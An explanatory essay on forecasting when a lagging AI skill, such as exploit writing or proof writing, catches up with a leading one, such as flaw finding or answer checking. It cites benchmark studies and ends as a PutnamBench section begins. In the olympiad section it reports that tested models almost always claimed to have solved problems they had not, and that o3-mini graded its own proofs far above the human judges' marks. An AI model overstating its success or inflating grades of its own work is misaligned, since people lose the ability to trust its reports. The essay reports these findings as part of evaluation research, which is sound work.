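# Forecasting when a lagging AI skill catches up with a leading one

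## How a catch-up date is calculated

AI models tend to acquire related abilities one after another. A model may recognise a correct answer some time before it can produce one, or write a sensible plan that it then fails to carry out. Researchers can measure both abilities in successive models and try to estimate the catch-up date, when the later ability will reach the level of the earlier one. These dates matter most when the first ability is useful and the second is dangerous, because people can use the time between them to prepare.

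In computer security, finding flaws is a leading AI skill and writing exploits, the code that uses a flaw to attack, is a lagging one. Anthropic, an AI company, reported in 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. The model was far worse at writing exploits, succeeding only twice in hundreds of attempts, according to the software news site InfoQ (2026). Anthropic thought it unlikely that this gap would last "very long", but did not forecast a date for it to close.

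Here finding flaws is the *leading skill*, the one that models show first, and exploiting them is the *lagging skill*. The *gap in points* is the difference between the two skills' scores on one date. The *lag in months* is the time from when the leading skill reaches a given level to when the lagging skill does. Neither can be calculated from the Firefox figures alone, because one is a count of flaws and the other is a share of attempts. Both skills need scores on a common scale, such as the percentage of a fixed set of flaws that a model finds and the percentage of the same set that it exploits.

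The gap and the lag can look very different for the same pair, as comparisons between whole models show. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best models with downloadable weights had trailed the best closed models by four months on average, or by 8 points on its index of general capability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines the lag as the trailing model's release date minus the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high. In June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, a level that a closed model had reached 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model scored 60. The lag was short even though the gap was nine points, and it did not indicate how long an open model would need to reach 60.

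"Catching up" is ambiguous too. *Catching up to a bar* means that the lagging skill reaches a fixed level, such as the leading skill's current level. *Parity*, or the crossing point, means that the two skills score the same on the same date. Parity comes later, often much later, because the leading skill keeps improving in the meantime.

### The crossing formula

Suppose that both skills improve along straight lines. The leading skill scores A today and gains a points a year; the lagging skill scores B and gains b points a year. After t years the scores are A + at and B + bt. Setting them equal and solving for t gives

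t = (A − B) / (b − a)

or today's gap divided by the difference in slopes. For catching up to the leader's present level, the leader's slope drops out and the time is (A − B) / b.

In an invented example, the leading skill scores 50% and gains 10 points a year, while the lagging skill scores 30% and gains 15. The 20-point gap closes by 5 points a year, so the skills reach parity in 4 years, both at 90%. But the lagging skill reaches 50%, the leader's current score, in 16 months (20/15 of a year). Two forecasters with the same data could therefore give different dates and both be right, if they define catching up differently.

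The table shows what happens if the lagging skill's slope is a little different from the estimate and everything else stays the same.

| Lagging skill's gain per year | Reaches the leader's present 50% | Parity | Score at parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 points | 14 months | 2.9 years | 79% |
| 15 points | 16 months | 4 years | 90% |
| 13 points | 18 months | 6.7 years | 117% |
| 10 points | 24 months | never | none |

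The 117% is of course impossible, and it is a warning about straight lines on a scale that ends at 100.

### Why the intervals are wide and lopsided

An error of two points a year in the lagging slope moves the bar date by about two months either way, but it moves parity across a range of nearly four years. The forecaster divides by 15 to get the bar date and by 5, the difference between two uncertain slopes, to get the parity date. Parity is more sensitive because two points is a larger fraction of 5 than of 15. Errors in the gap have less effect. A gap of 18 or 22 points instead of 20 puts parity at 3.6 or 4.4 years.

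Errors in the estimated closing speed affect the catch-up date unevenly. If a 20-point gap is closing at 5 points a year, parity is 4 years away. Underestimating the speed by 2 points a year adds 2.7 years to that forecast, while overestimating it by the same amount subtracts only 1.1. If the data support any speed from 1 to 9 points a year, parity could be anywhere from 2.2 to 20 years away, with the central estimate still at 4. The interval around a catch-up date should therefore extend much further on the late side, and a symmetrical one such as "four years, give or take two" is almost always wrong.

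The difference between two straight lines is also a straight line, so finding where they cross reduces to the simpler problem of finding where one line hits zero. GraphPad, a statistics software company, explains in its documentation why the confidence interval for such a point extends further on one side, and notes that the asymmetry is most noticeable when the data points are few and widely scattered. Most AI benchmark histories fit that description, with each new model adding one point.

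The interval for the catch-up date can be unbounded as well as lopsided. If the range of closing speeds runs from −1 to 11 points a year, the data do not rule out a slowly widening gap, so parity comes in 1.8 years at the earliest and possibly never. The speed of −1 corresponds to a crossing 20 years in the past. Fieller's theorem, a standard method for the interval of a ratio, allows for this. *A review of instrumental variable estimators for Mendelian randomization* explains, for a ratio in medical statistics, that the method can return an ordinary interval, everything outside an interval, or an interval with no bounds at all. Either of the last two results means that the data do not fix a date.

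Many forecasters get their intervals by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the data at random thousands of times, refitting the curve each time and collecting the dates. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) used 10,000 redraws to estimate when AI models would solve 90% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The target there is a fixed score, which a rising curve always reaches eventually. Parity requires two curves to cross, and in some redraws they will have no future crossing. The forecaster has to count those redraws as "never", because leaving them out makes the interval narrower and the date earlier than the data support.

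### Saturation and log-odds

A benchmark is saturated when scores are so near its maximum that it no longer tells models apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how common this is across 60 language-model benchmarks. For each one, they divided the difference between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that difference to get a signal-to-noise ratio, R. Their index is exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap between the top five models becomes small relative to its standard error. Their formula deliberately discounts the size of large tests, and it gives an index of 0.86 to a benchmark of 400 questions on which the top five models score between 92% and 95%. They counted an index of 0.7 or above as high, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks met that threshold. The index alone does not distinguish saturation from what they call stagnation,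 where the best models are all stuck at the same middling score.

Saturation can make the parity date for a pair of skills misleading. If the leading skill's score stops rising because its test has no harder questions left, the leader's slope a falls to zero and the formula for parity becomes the formula for the bar. In the invented case, a test on which no model could score above 50% would bring parity forward from 4 years to 16 months, even though the lagging skill would improve no faster. The ceiling can be below 100%, since faulty questions can keep every model from a perfect score.

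A gain of the same number of percentage points removes a larger share of a model's errors when its score is already high. Going from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of the errors, while going from 90% to 100% removes all of them. Forecasters therefore often convert scores into *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate, or ln(p / (1 − p)). A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.20 and 95% has 2.94. On this scale, going from 90% to 95% is about as large a gain as going from 50% to 68%, because each slightly more than doubles the odds of success.

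Converting percentages to log-odds changes what counts as catching up. If the two skills again start at 50% and 30%, and both gain log-odds at the same rate, the lagging skill will be at 89% when the leader reaches 95%, and at just under 98% when the leader reaches 99%. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 6 and then to little more than 1, so someone plotting percentages would conclude that the lagging skill is catching up quickly, even though the gap in log-odds has not changed.

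Pimpale and colleagues fitted S-shaped curves to benchmark scores, which amounts to fitting straight lines to the log-odds. The table row with the impossible result shows the benefit. If the first year's gains of 10 and 13 points are converted to log-odds and extended at the same rate, the skills reach parity after 5.3 years, both at about 90%. But the choice of scale is an assumption. If both skills gain 10 points in the first year, straight lines through the scores never meet, while straight lines through the log-odds meet after about 23 years, and one year of data can't show which forecast is right. Using log-odds also assumes that the true ceiling is 100%, and it magnifies small errors in scores near that ceiling. A skill also may not follow an S-curve over time. On a task with many steps, where one failure spoils the whole, scores can stay near zero for years before they rise.

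### Women, men and the 100 metres

The best-known crossing forecast outside AI concerns sprinting. In *Momentous sprint at the 2156 Olympics?*, a one-page paper in *Nature*, Tatem, Guerra and colleagues (2004) plotted the winning times in the men's and women's Olympic 100 metres over the previous century and fitted a straight line to each set. The lines accounted for 88% of the variation in the men's times and 79% in the women's, and more complicated curves did not fit significantly better. For the 2008 Games, the lines gave 10.57 ± 0.232 seconds for women and 9.73 ± 0.144 seconds for men. Extended further, they crossed just before the 2156 Games, where the projected winning times were 8.079 seconds for women and 8.098 seconds for men.

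The formula reproduces the 2156 crossing. Between 2008 and 2156, the women's line falls by about 0.0168 seconds a year and the men's by 0.0110. Dividing the 2008 gap of 0.84 seconds by the difference in slopes, 0.0058, gives 145 years. Dividing by such a small number should produce a wide and lopsided interval. The 95% interval ran from the 2064 Games to the 2788 Games, which is 92 years before 2156 to 632 years after it.

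Kenneth Rice soon objected in a letter to *Nature* that the same lines lead to times below zero in about 2636. Calling Bullshit's *The gender gap in 100-meter dash times*, a case study for teaching statistics, reprints the letter. Extending the lines back to the first ancient Olympics in 776 BC gives a winning time of about 40 seconds, a brisk walk. Both objections rule out using the lines to describe the distant future, because that means extending them many times beyond the data without any idea of the mechanism. They leave open whether women might overtake men before the predicted times become absurd.

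Calling Bullshit added the results of the three Games after 2004. All of them fell within the original intervals, but the women's times were well above their line, and refitting it with these twelve years of results delayed the predicted crossing by more than eighty years. The earlier fit was easily shifted because it had only 18 women's finals to draw on, as women first ran the Olympic 100 metres in 1928.

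Rohrer (2024), in *Researcher bias and the enduring gap*, objected that the forecast relied on one ten-second race every four years when world records and hundreds of other competitions were available. The records had begun to flatten in the 1980s, some twenty years before the forecast. With so few points, the finding that a curve fitted no better than a line is weak evidence that the trend is straight. In 1992 two physiologists had made the same kind of forecast, also in *Nature*, predicting that the fastest women would overtake the fastest men in the marathon in 1998, which did not happen. By Rohrer's count, the gap between men's and women's world records in every Olympic running event is about what it was in 1990.

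*Universality, Limits and Predictability of Gold-Medal Performances at the Olympic Games* instead uses a model with a floor, estimating a limiting time for each sex. Its curves never cross and settle about 14% apart, though the women's limit is poorly determined, again because there were too few races. Whether there was a crossing date to forecast therefore depended on the choice of curve, and the Olympic results could hardly settle that choice.

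Rohrer attributes the sprint forecast and others like it to bias. Tatem's account suggests a lighter explanation. In HealthDay's *Women Will Outsprint Men at 100 Meters -- Maybe*, he said the group had been calculating the burden of malaria in Kenya, got talking about the coming Olympics and wrote up what they saw. Unlike many AI forecasts, the paper gave an interval and made predictions for the next Games.

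### What a fair test needs

A forecast can be checked only if it gives a date, which rules out "not very long". It also needs an interval narrow enough that the result could fall outside it. The sprint interval extends beyond the lifetime of everyone who might want to check it, so only the near-term predictions can test the forecast, and they were too imprecise to do so. Between 2008 and 2020 the two lines converge by only about 0.07 seconds, less than the margin of error on either winner's predicted time in a single final. Results could therefore fall within those margins whether or not the gap was closing.

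The forecaster must also state in advance which test and scale they will use, and whether the target is a fixed score or parity with the leading skill. For AI models, they must include the *scaffold*, which is the software, tools and prompts placed around a model. Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% on SWE-bench Verified from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple scaffold, while the best public scaffold known to use that model got 62.2%. This 29-point difference is larger than the whole gap in the invented case, even though the model is the same. A lagging skill can therefore appear to catch up suddenly because someone built better tools for it.

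Last, the forecast needs to be compared with a simple baseline, which assumes that the lag or the gap stays as it is. This assumption has worked well for sprinters. *Expanding the Gap* (Hallam and Amorim, 2022) found that the average difference between the top 20 men and the top 20 women over 100 metres stayed between 9.75% and 11% from 2001 to 2020. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) calls this kind of forecast *persistence* and tests it on 19 AI models and 12 datasets sorted by date. Predicting a model's score on next year's data from this year's score alone cut the average error by about a third compared with averaging all past years. In monthly forecasts, every method that modelled the trend did better than persistence. The study kept the models fixed and changed only the data, so the result does not carry over directly to new and better models,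 but it shows that persistence is a strong baseline that trend-fitting can sometimes beat.

In the invented case, the lagging skill now scores 30%, a level the leading skill passed two years ago. If that 24-month lag persists, the lagging skill will reach 50% in 24 months, rather than the 16 months the trend lines predict. At month 16, long before parity is due, the trend forecast is 50% and the persistence forecast is about 43%. That gap is small compared with the errors such forecasts can have. When Pimpale and colleagues fitted S-curves to the release dates of earlier models and used them to predict the best later ones, the typical miss was 12.5 points. Finding out which forecast does better will therefore usually require several pairs of skills.

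## Recognising a right answer and producing one

The most general pair of skills is judging whether an answer is right and producing a right answer. The difference between how well a model does the two is its *generation-verification gap*. According to *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), the literature repeatedly finds that judging is typically easier, which the paper describes as reassuring. Much AI training relies on this. For example, a developer can have a model write many answers to a question, let it pick out the ones it judges to be right, and train it on those.

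### Why judging might come first

A model judging an answer only has to choose between yes and no, while a model writing one has to get the whole answer right. Guessing scores 50% on a balanced judging test and almost nothing on a writing test, so part of any gap between the two scores comes from the test format.

Many solutions are also easier to check than to find. Confirming that 89 times 97 is 8,633 is quicker than finding those two factors from 8,633 alone. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies this idea to reasoning by treating a solution as a path of deductions from a starting point to a conclusion. The writer has to find a path, while the judge only has to check the one given. For a long proof, this advantage may be smaller than it looks, because the judge has to check every step and missing one error makes the verdict wrong.

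Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three kinds of gap:

- A *factual* gap is the difference between recognising a fact and recalling it, as when someone knows a name on seeing it in a list. Researchers can score both skills objectively and trace them to particular training sentences.
- A *computational* gap arises where checking a solution takes less work than finding it. The scores are again objective, but the skill draws on a large, scattered set of training examples.
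- An *aesthetic* gap is the difference between recognising good writing or art and making it. It has no objective score, so a forecaster could not say when it had closed.

### An experiment with invented facts

In May 2026, Davidson and colleagues reported an experiment to find when each skill appears during training. They used 150 invented facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, because it is nearly impossible to estimate how often a real fact occurs in a model's training data. The facts covered politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias, and each came in ten wordings.

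The researchers trained open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families on these sentences. They used two models from each family, a small one with 3 to 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and a larger one with 11 to 14 billion. After every epoch (one pass through the sentences), they asked each model to name the cure, to judge the true answer and to judge a false one. None of these questions appeared in the training text. To offset the models' tendency to agree, they asked for each judgement both as "is this correct?" and as "is this incorrect?". They also asked whether Hoibalbali cures malaria, in case the models were learning to say yes whenever the name came up. Scores on such control questions hardly changed.

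All eight models got better at judging the facts before they got better at producing them. At some stages a model judged the facts well above chance but could produce almost none of them. The gap usually closed as both skills approached their maximum, and it closed sooner in the larger models. Phi-4 Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, kept a gap throughout. Developers could not have detected the gap from the training loss, the prediction error they watch during training, because it could fall steadily while the gap opened, peaked and closed.

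The researchers then continued training on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed. Their ability to judge them declined more slowly and then levelled off, staying higher in larger models and in those that had trained longer on the invented facts. Training on unrelated facts could therefore reopen a gap between the two abilities after it had closed.

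When the researchers changed a fact by replacing the old answer with a new one in every training sentence, the models switched to producing the new answer but accepted both answers when asked to judge them. The new sentences didn't say that the old answer was now wrong, and real news reports seldom do either. Which skill leads therefore depends on the false statements used in the test. Models could judge well when the wrong answers are random, but their judging would lag behind their producing when the wrong answer is the outdated one.

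These facts were simpler and more densely packed than ordinary text, and were introduced only after the models' main training. Davidson and colleagues think the effects would be at least as strong with natural data, but they did not test this on a model trained from scratch.

### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Nobody outside OpenAI and Google can control what GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 learn from, so for these models Davidson and colleagues used real facts that get different amounts of coverage: closing prices of the S&P 500 share index, final scores of NBA basketball games and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery, from 2002 to 2024. They made false versions by changing a price by up to 2%, a score by up to ten points, or two of the five lottery numbers by up to 20.

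The facts fell into the same three stages as in the experiment. With very little coverage, a model could neither produce nor judge a fact. With more coverage it could only judge the fact, and with even more it could do both. Recent events tended to be further along than old ones. Share prices reached the last stage earliest, and lottery numbers did not fully reach it for any year. Basketball games from 2013 were in the middle. GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted the true score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time.

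The table shows averages over the three datasets, with the models set to low reasoning effort.

| Model | Produces the fact | Accepts a true statement | Rejects a false one | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 28 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 33 |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 20 |
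| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 31 |

The gap here is the average of the two judging scores minus the producing score. GPT 5.4 Nano has the widest gap, but it judged worse than a coin flip would. It also declined to answer many of the harder producing questions but never declined to judge, which partly explains its producing score of zero. Davidson and colleagues define a corrected judging score that subtracts what constant guessing would earn, but the gaps here use uncorrected scores. A forecaster who compared only the last column would mistake Nano for the model with the most unused knowledge.

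Letting the models reason for longer did not help them produce more facts. It made GPT 5.4 more likely to accept both true and false statements, and its gap widened slightly to 30 points. This would be expected if the models lacked exposure to the facts, since reasoning can't supply a lottery number that a model never learned.

An earlier study by Song and colleagues found no gap for the Qwen-2 models on Natural Questions, a test of general knowledge. Davidson and colleagues reply that the training data probably covered those facts so well that the gap had already closed. That is plausible, but without knowing what was in the data, it is hard to tell whether there was ever a gap.

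### A lag measured in exposure

The lag for a fact therefore depends on how much text about it a model is trained on. Suppose a model needs 20 sentences about a fact to recognise it and 60 to produce it. A famous share price appears in thousands of articles, so a model learns to do both in one training run, and the lag is zero months. If only 30 sentences exist about a lottery draw, a model will be able to recognise the result but not produce it, and the same will be true of later models unless their developers repeat those sentences more often in training. Averaging the two lags would give a number of months that is wrong for both facts.

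Forecasters can still use calendar time as a proxy for exposure while each new model trains on more text than the last. The proxy fails when a developer changes the mix of data, makes a smaller model or later trains the model on something unrelated. Davidson and colleagues gave no date by which producing right answers would catch up with recognising them, and one can't be derived from their results.

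A forecast in units of training is possible, though. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, modelled what happens when a model trains on answers that it has selected from its own output. Their measure of producing is the model's average uncertainty about a single answer. Their measure of judging is its uncertainty about the answer it selects from several. They assume that the gap between the two drives improvement and that producing improves faster than judging. The gap after t epochs is then

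G(t) ≈ δe^(−k(α − β)t) + G∞

Here α and β set how fast producing and judging improve, k is how strongly the gap drives that improvement, and δ is the part of the gap that training will remove. G∞ is the part that remains, which need not be zero. The curve matched their experiments on several models, and judging stayed ahead of producing throughout those experiments.

A straight-line forecast can wrongly predict parity when the gap between two skills levels off above zero. If a gap starts at 20 and each epoch halves its excess over 5, it will be 12.5 after one epoch and 8.75 after two. A line through the first two values, 20 and 12.5, reaches zero after about 2.7 epochs. The gap never falls below 5, so the skills never reach parity, although producing answers may still reach the level at which judging them started. The fitted curve avoids this mistake, but its unit of time is an epoch of one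 training method on one model. Converting epochs to months would require a separate forecast of what developers will do.

### Models that wrote well and judged poorly

In 2023, models' skill at producing right answers seemed to be ahead of their skill at recognising them. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu et al., 2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with crowd workers on 13 language datasets that included dialogue, summaries and common-sense questions. Each task had two versions, one asking for a written answer and one asking for the right choice from a list. On ten datasets, at least one model did better than people at writing but worse at choosing. On seven of those, both models did.

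The supposed paradox compares models with people. West and colleagues hypothesise that a model that writes as well as a person will judge worse than that person, which can be true even if the model's judging score is higher than its writing score. In their image tests, accuracy was higher for judging than for generating, though one system made the pictures and others judged them. The study is therefore weaker evidence than its title suggests against the usual order, in which models recognise right answers before they can produce them.

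It did find that GPT-4's judging could be fragile. GPT-4 picked the right summary of a news article every time when the wrong options had little to do with the article, but 19% of the time when they were wrong in subtle ways. People's accuracy stayed high. GPT-4 also made mistakes about its own writing. After producing a story in which three friends spent years sketching designs for a house, it answered that they had sketched only one design.

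West and colleagues suggest several causes, none of which they tested. Training rewards a model for reproducing text and encourages understanding only where it helps with that. Models are also trained on far more text than any person could read, so they may reuse a known solution where a person would have to work it out. And developers may have favoured writing because people find it harder and will pay more for it.

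Part of the disagreement with Davidson and colleagues comes from differences between the tasks. An article has many acceptable summaries, and a writer can choose an easy one, whereas a judge must assess whatever options the examiner supplies. A question about a capital city has only one right answer. The false options matter in both cases, since it is much easier to reject "Banana" than "London" as the capital of France. Davidson and colleagues consider it an open question why the direction of the gap varies between tasks.

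### Models as graders of proofs

Proofs are a harder test of judging, because a grader cannot just compare a final answer with a key. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions to 80 recent olympiad-level problems, most of them open-ended. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions, and counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake. Each model then marked its own steps. All three judged more of their steps correctly than they had written correctly, except on a few problems.

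This is direct evidence that judging leads writing, but the comparison favours judging. A model that approved every step it had written would agree with the experts on exactly the steps that were right, so its judging score would equal its writing score, and any ability to spot errors would put judging ahead. A better measure is the *balanced F1 score*, the harmonic mean of the share of correct steps accepted and the share of incorrect steps rejected. A judge that approves everything scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 50. On steps from all three models, GPT-5 scored 86, Gemini 2.5 Pro 83 and Claude Sonnet 4 only 60. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, scored 18 because it passed nearly every step.

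*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less favourable result for judging. The test has 888 proofs of university-level problems, and a model has to give a verdict and explain it in a way that matches the experts' analysis. The best score was 65, by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort scored 76 for its verdicts alone and 65 once the explanation counted, so it reached some correct verdicts for faulty reasons.

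Kong and colleagues directly compared how well models wrote and judged proofs on 31 doctoral-level problems. Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher at judging (63) than at writing (51), while GPT-5.5 at its highest effort scored slightly lower at judging (58) than at writing (62). Across 11 models, the rank correlation between writing and overall judging was only 0.21, where 1 would mean the same ranking on both. The correlation between writing and rejecting bad proofs was 0.78. Models that wrote better proofs were better at catching errors, but some were also too strict. In the full set, GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them over minor issues such as conventional omissions or choices of notation.

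The open model gpt-oss-120b served as a judge in both of these studies and in a third. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave judges a correct reference solution with each olympiad proof and asked for a score that amounted to pass or fail. The table shows the model's balanced F1 score for verdicts on whole proofs. The figure of 85 follows from other measures that Grayzel published.

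| Study | Proofs judged | Score of gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Pandit and colleagues | 200 olympiad-level solutions by three models of 2025 | 84 |
| Grayzel | 1,000 olympiad solutions, with a reference solution | 85 |
| Kong and colleagues | 888 university-level proofs, chosen as hard to judge | 55 |

The same model could appear to be a good judge in one study and little better than chance in the other. The choice of proofs probably explains much of this difference. Kong and colleagues had another model judge each candidate proof several times, and they kept plausible proofs on which its verdicts varied. Pandit and colleagues kept ordinary output, including 72 solutions by Claude Sonnet 4. Only four of those were entirely right, and the errors in the rest were the easiest to catch.

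In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models as both writers and judges of solutions to problems with known final answers. Judges were better at recognising correct solutions when the problem was easy, and better at catching errors when a weak model had made them. A judge's own ability to solve problems mattered most at medium difficulty. It made little difference on easy problems and helped only within limits on hard ones.

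These effects make judging skill hard to track over time. If every new model judges the latest proofs, errors become harder to spot as the writers improve, so judging scores can stay flat while the skill grows. Only a fixed set of proofs avoids this, but scores on it may saturate. None of these studies forecast when writing would catch up with judging, and on the 31 shared problems the answer would already differ between models.

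Grayzel's judges had a reference solution, which is often unavailable in practice. It left them less to work out for themselves, which may be why cheap models did as well as expensive ones. The best systems agreed with the human verdict on 84% to 88% of a sample of 200 proofs. Failing every proof would have produced 71.5% agreement, but the better judges' agreement was still substantial after correction for chance.

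Judging looks even weaker when compared with human experts. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, making 48 solutions that deserved a range of marks from 0 to 7. They measured agreement using a statistic that corrects for chance and penalises large differences in marks more than small ones. Two experts agreed with each other at 0.76. All 14 models stayed below 0.70 even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best reached 0.53 without them. Several models gave marks that were too high. Kimi-K2.5, for example, gave over two marks too many on average in one set of runs.

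These results, from October 2026, are compatible with Grayzel's, because deciding how many marks to deduct for a subtle flaw is harder than deciding whether a proof passes, and a planted error sits in an otherwise sound solution. The results are also compatible with Pandit and colleagues' finding that models judge their own steps better than they write them. Ospanov and colleagues compared models with experts and did not measure how well the same models write proofs, so we can't tell from their study which skill leads.

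Training a model to judge can also change the gap quickly. Kong and colleagues took Intern-S2-Preview-35B, one of the weakest models at writing proofs in their study, and trained it on about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs. They then had it check each proof eight times and accept only those that passed every time. On 94 held-out proofs, its score for verdicts rose from 62 to 82, compared with 71 for GPT-5.5 at its highest effort. A trend fitted to general-purpose models would not have predicted that jump, because it came from training a specialist.

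## Final answers, written proofs and machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, a right answer can mean a correct final answer, a correct written proof or a machine-checked proof, and AI models became good at these one after another. Even an easy question shows the difference: what is the largest whole number that divides n³ − n for every whole number n?

Trying n = 2, 3, 4 and 5 gives 6, 24, 60 and 120, which are all multiples of 6, so 6 is a sensible guess. The guess is correct, and a contest that marks only the *final answer* would give it full credit, although checking four cases does not prove that the pattern holds for other values of n.

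A *written proof* has to cover every n. The expression n³ − n equals (n − 1) × n × (n + 1), the product of three consecutive numbers. At least one of them is even and one is a multiple of 3, so 6 always divides the product. No larger number works, because n = 2 gives 6. A human grader would accept this argument.

A *machine-checked proof* is written in a formal language, usually Lean, and a program confirms that every step follows. Somebody first has to translate the question into Lean. The prover then has to justify even the fact that one of three consecutive numbers is a multiple of 3, by proving it or citing a theorem from Lean's library. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the company's mathematicians could sketch their solution to one contest problem in a couple of paragraphs, but its AI prover needed 2,054 lines of Lean and 518 minutes for the same idea.

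There are therefore two lags to measure, one from final answers to written proofs and one from written proofs to machine-checked ones.

### Olympiad proofs, 2025 to 2026

Most of the measurements come from MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT that tests models on contests soon after the problems come out. By early 2025 the best models matched top human contestants on the AIME, an American contest in which every answer is a whole number. Contestants who do well on it go on to the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which asks for proofs.

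*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on the six problems of the 2025 USAMO. Seven scored below 5%. A May update of DeepSeek-R1 did best, with 12.6 of the 42 points (30%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 10.3 (about 25%). The models often skipped crucial steps as "trivial" or assumed that a pattern in small cases would continue, which is how one guesses the 6 in the example above. They almost always claimed to have solved the problem.

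In July 2025 a version of Gemini called Deep Think reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where no AI system could solve one particular problem of the six. There were no formal rules for AI participation that year, according to *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*. Ordinary models were still far behind. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested six of them on the same problems, and the best, GPT-5, scored 38% of the points, three short of a bronze medal. Each model wrote 32 proofs per problem, compared them in a knockout tournament and submitted the winner. One of the human graders looked at some of the unselected proofs and estimated that scores would have been below 10% without this selection.

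Eight months later, GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% on the 2026 USAMO, and its successor, GPT-5.5, then reached 98.2% (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, *Beyond Benchmarks*, 2026).

The length of the first lag depends on the level of performance. AI models matched top human contestants on final answers by March 2025 at the latest and on proofs in July, so that lag was at least four months. At 90% of the marks, the lag was about eight months. Grok 4, released in July 2025, averaged just over 90% on four final-answer contests, and GPT-5.4 passed 90% on proofs in March 2026. The true figure may be shorter, because olympiads are annual and a model could have reached 90% before there was a new olympiad to test it on. Grok 4 was also released after those four contests, which may have inflated its score.

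Both estimates compare different problems, and olympiad problems are harder than AIME problems even when no proof is required. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, separated the effect of harder problems from the effect of requiring a proof. Their corpus, first released in June 2025, holds 5,062 proofs by six models, which human judges marked as correct or incorrect. For one part, they took contest problems with a numerical answer, kept the solutions that got the number right and checked the reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 8% of its final-answer accuracy when a valid proof was also required, while o3, whose final answers were about as good, lost almost 30%.

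So most of Gemini's drop from the AIME to the USAMO probably came from harder problems rather than the need to write proofs. A lag measured between the two contests therefore partly reflects their difference in difficulty.

The same confusion can make the lagging skill appear to overtake the leading one. In spring 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 95% on the USAMO proofs but 82% on MathArena's final-answer problems, because those included a set chosen because earlier models had failed to solve them. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47% on the proofs and 78% on the final answers. A forecaster tracking only OpenAI's models would have concluded that proofs had caught up, despite the 31-point gap in Anthropic's results.

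### How the grading changed

Four people with experience of olympiads or of national team selection graded the 2025 proofs. The USAMO publishes no marking scheme, so they built one from solutions on a mathematics forum. Two of them marked each proof independently, out of seven points. The proofs were meant to be anonymous, but the team added five models after the first round of grading, and the judges could partly tell which proofs came from those models. The top four scorers were all among these five. This is a weakness in the grading, but it could hardly explain a difference between 2 points and 10.

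Petrov and colleagues also tried using models as graders, and this failed badly. The human judges gave o3-mini's proofs 0.9 points out of 42, while o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5. A study that relied on such graders would have found almost no lag.

By 2026, models did much of the grading. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the marking schemes, which the researchers revised heavily, and rewrote every proof in a standard format. A jury of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then marked the proofs. If the three marks were close, the proof received the lowest one. If not, each model was given the others' assessments and marked the proof again. Finally, the researchers reviewed every solution by hand alongside the jury's explanations.

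This human review left GPT-5.4's score at 95.2% and raised those of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.6 points each. But it was less independent than the 2025 grading. On the two geometry problems, where some proofs contained pages of algebra, the reviewers assumed that the jury had found every relevant error. GPT-5.4 was also one of its own judges, although the other two models gave it almost the same mark.

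Results from the Putnam, the leading undergraduate mathematics contest in the United States and Canada, support the general picture. In December 2025 its official jury graded AI solutions alongside the best human ones. A DeepSeek model in a proof-writing scaffold scored 86%, which would have put it among the top three contestants. The jurors knew that an AI had written the solutions, but not which one.

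### PutnamBench

The second lag is easier to measure because models have attempted the same problems in both forms. *PutnamBench* (2024) translates past Putnam problems into Lean and reports that no method tested solved more than 1% of them.

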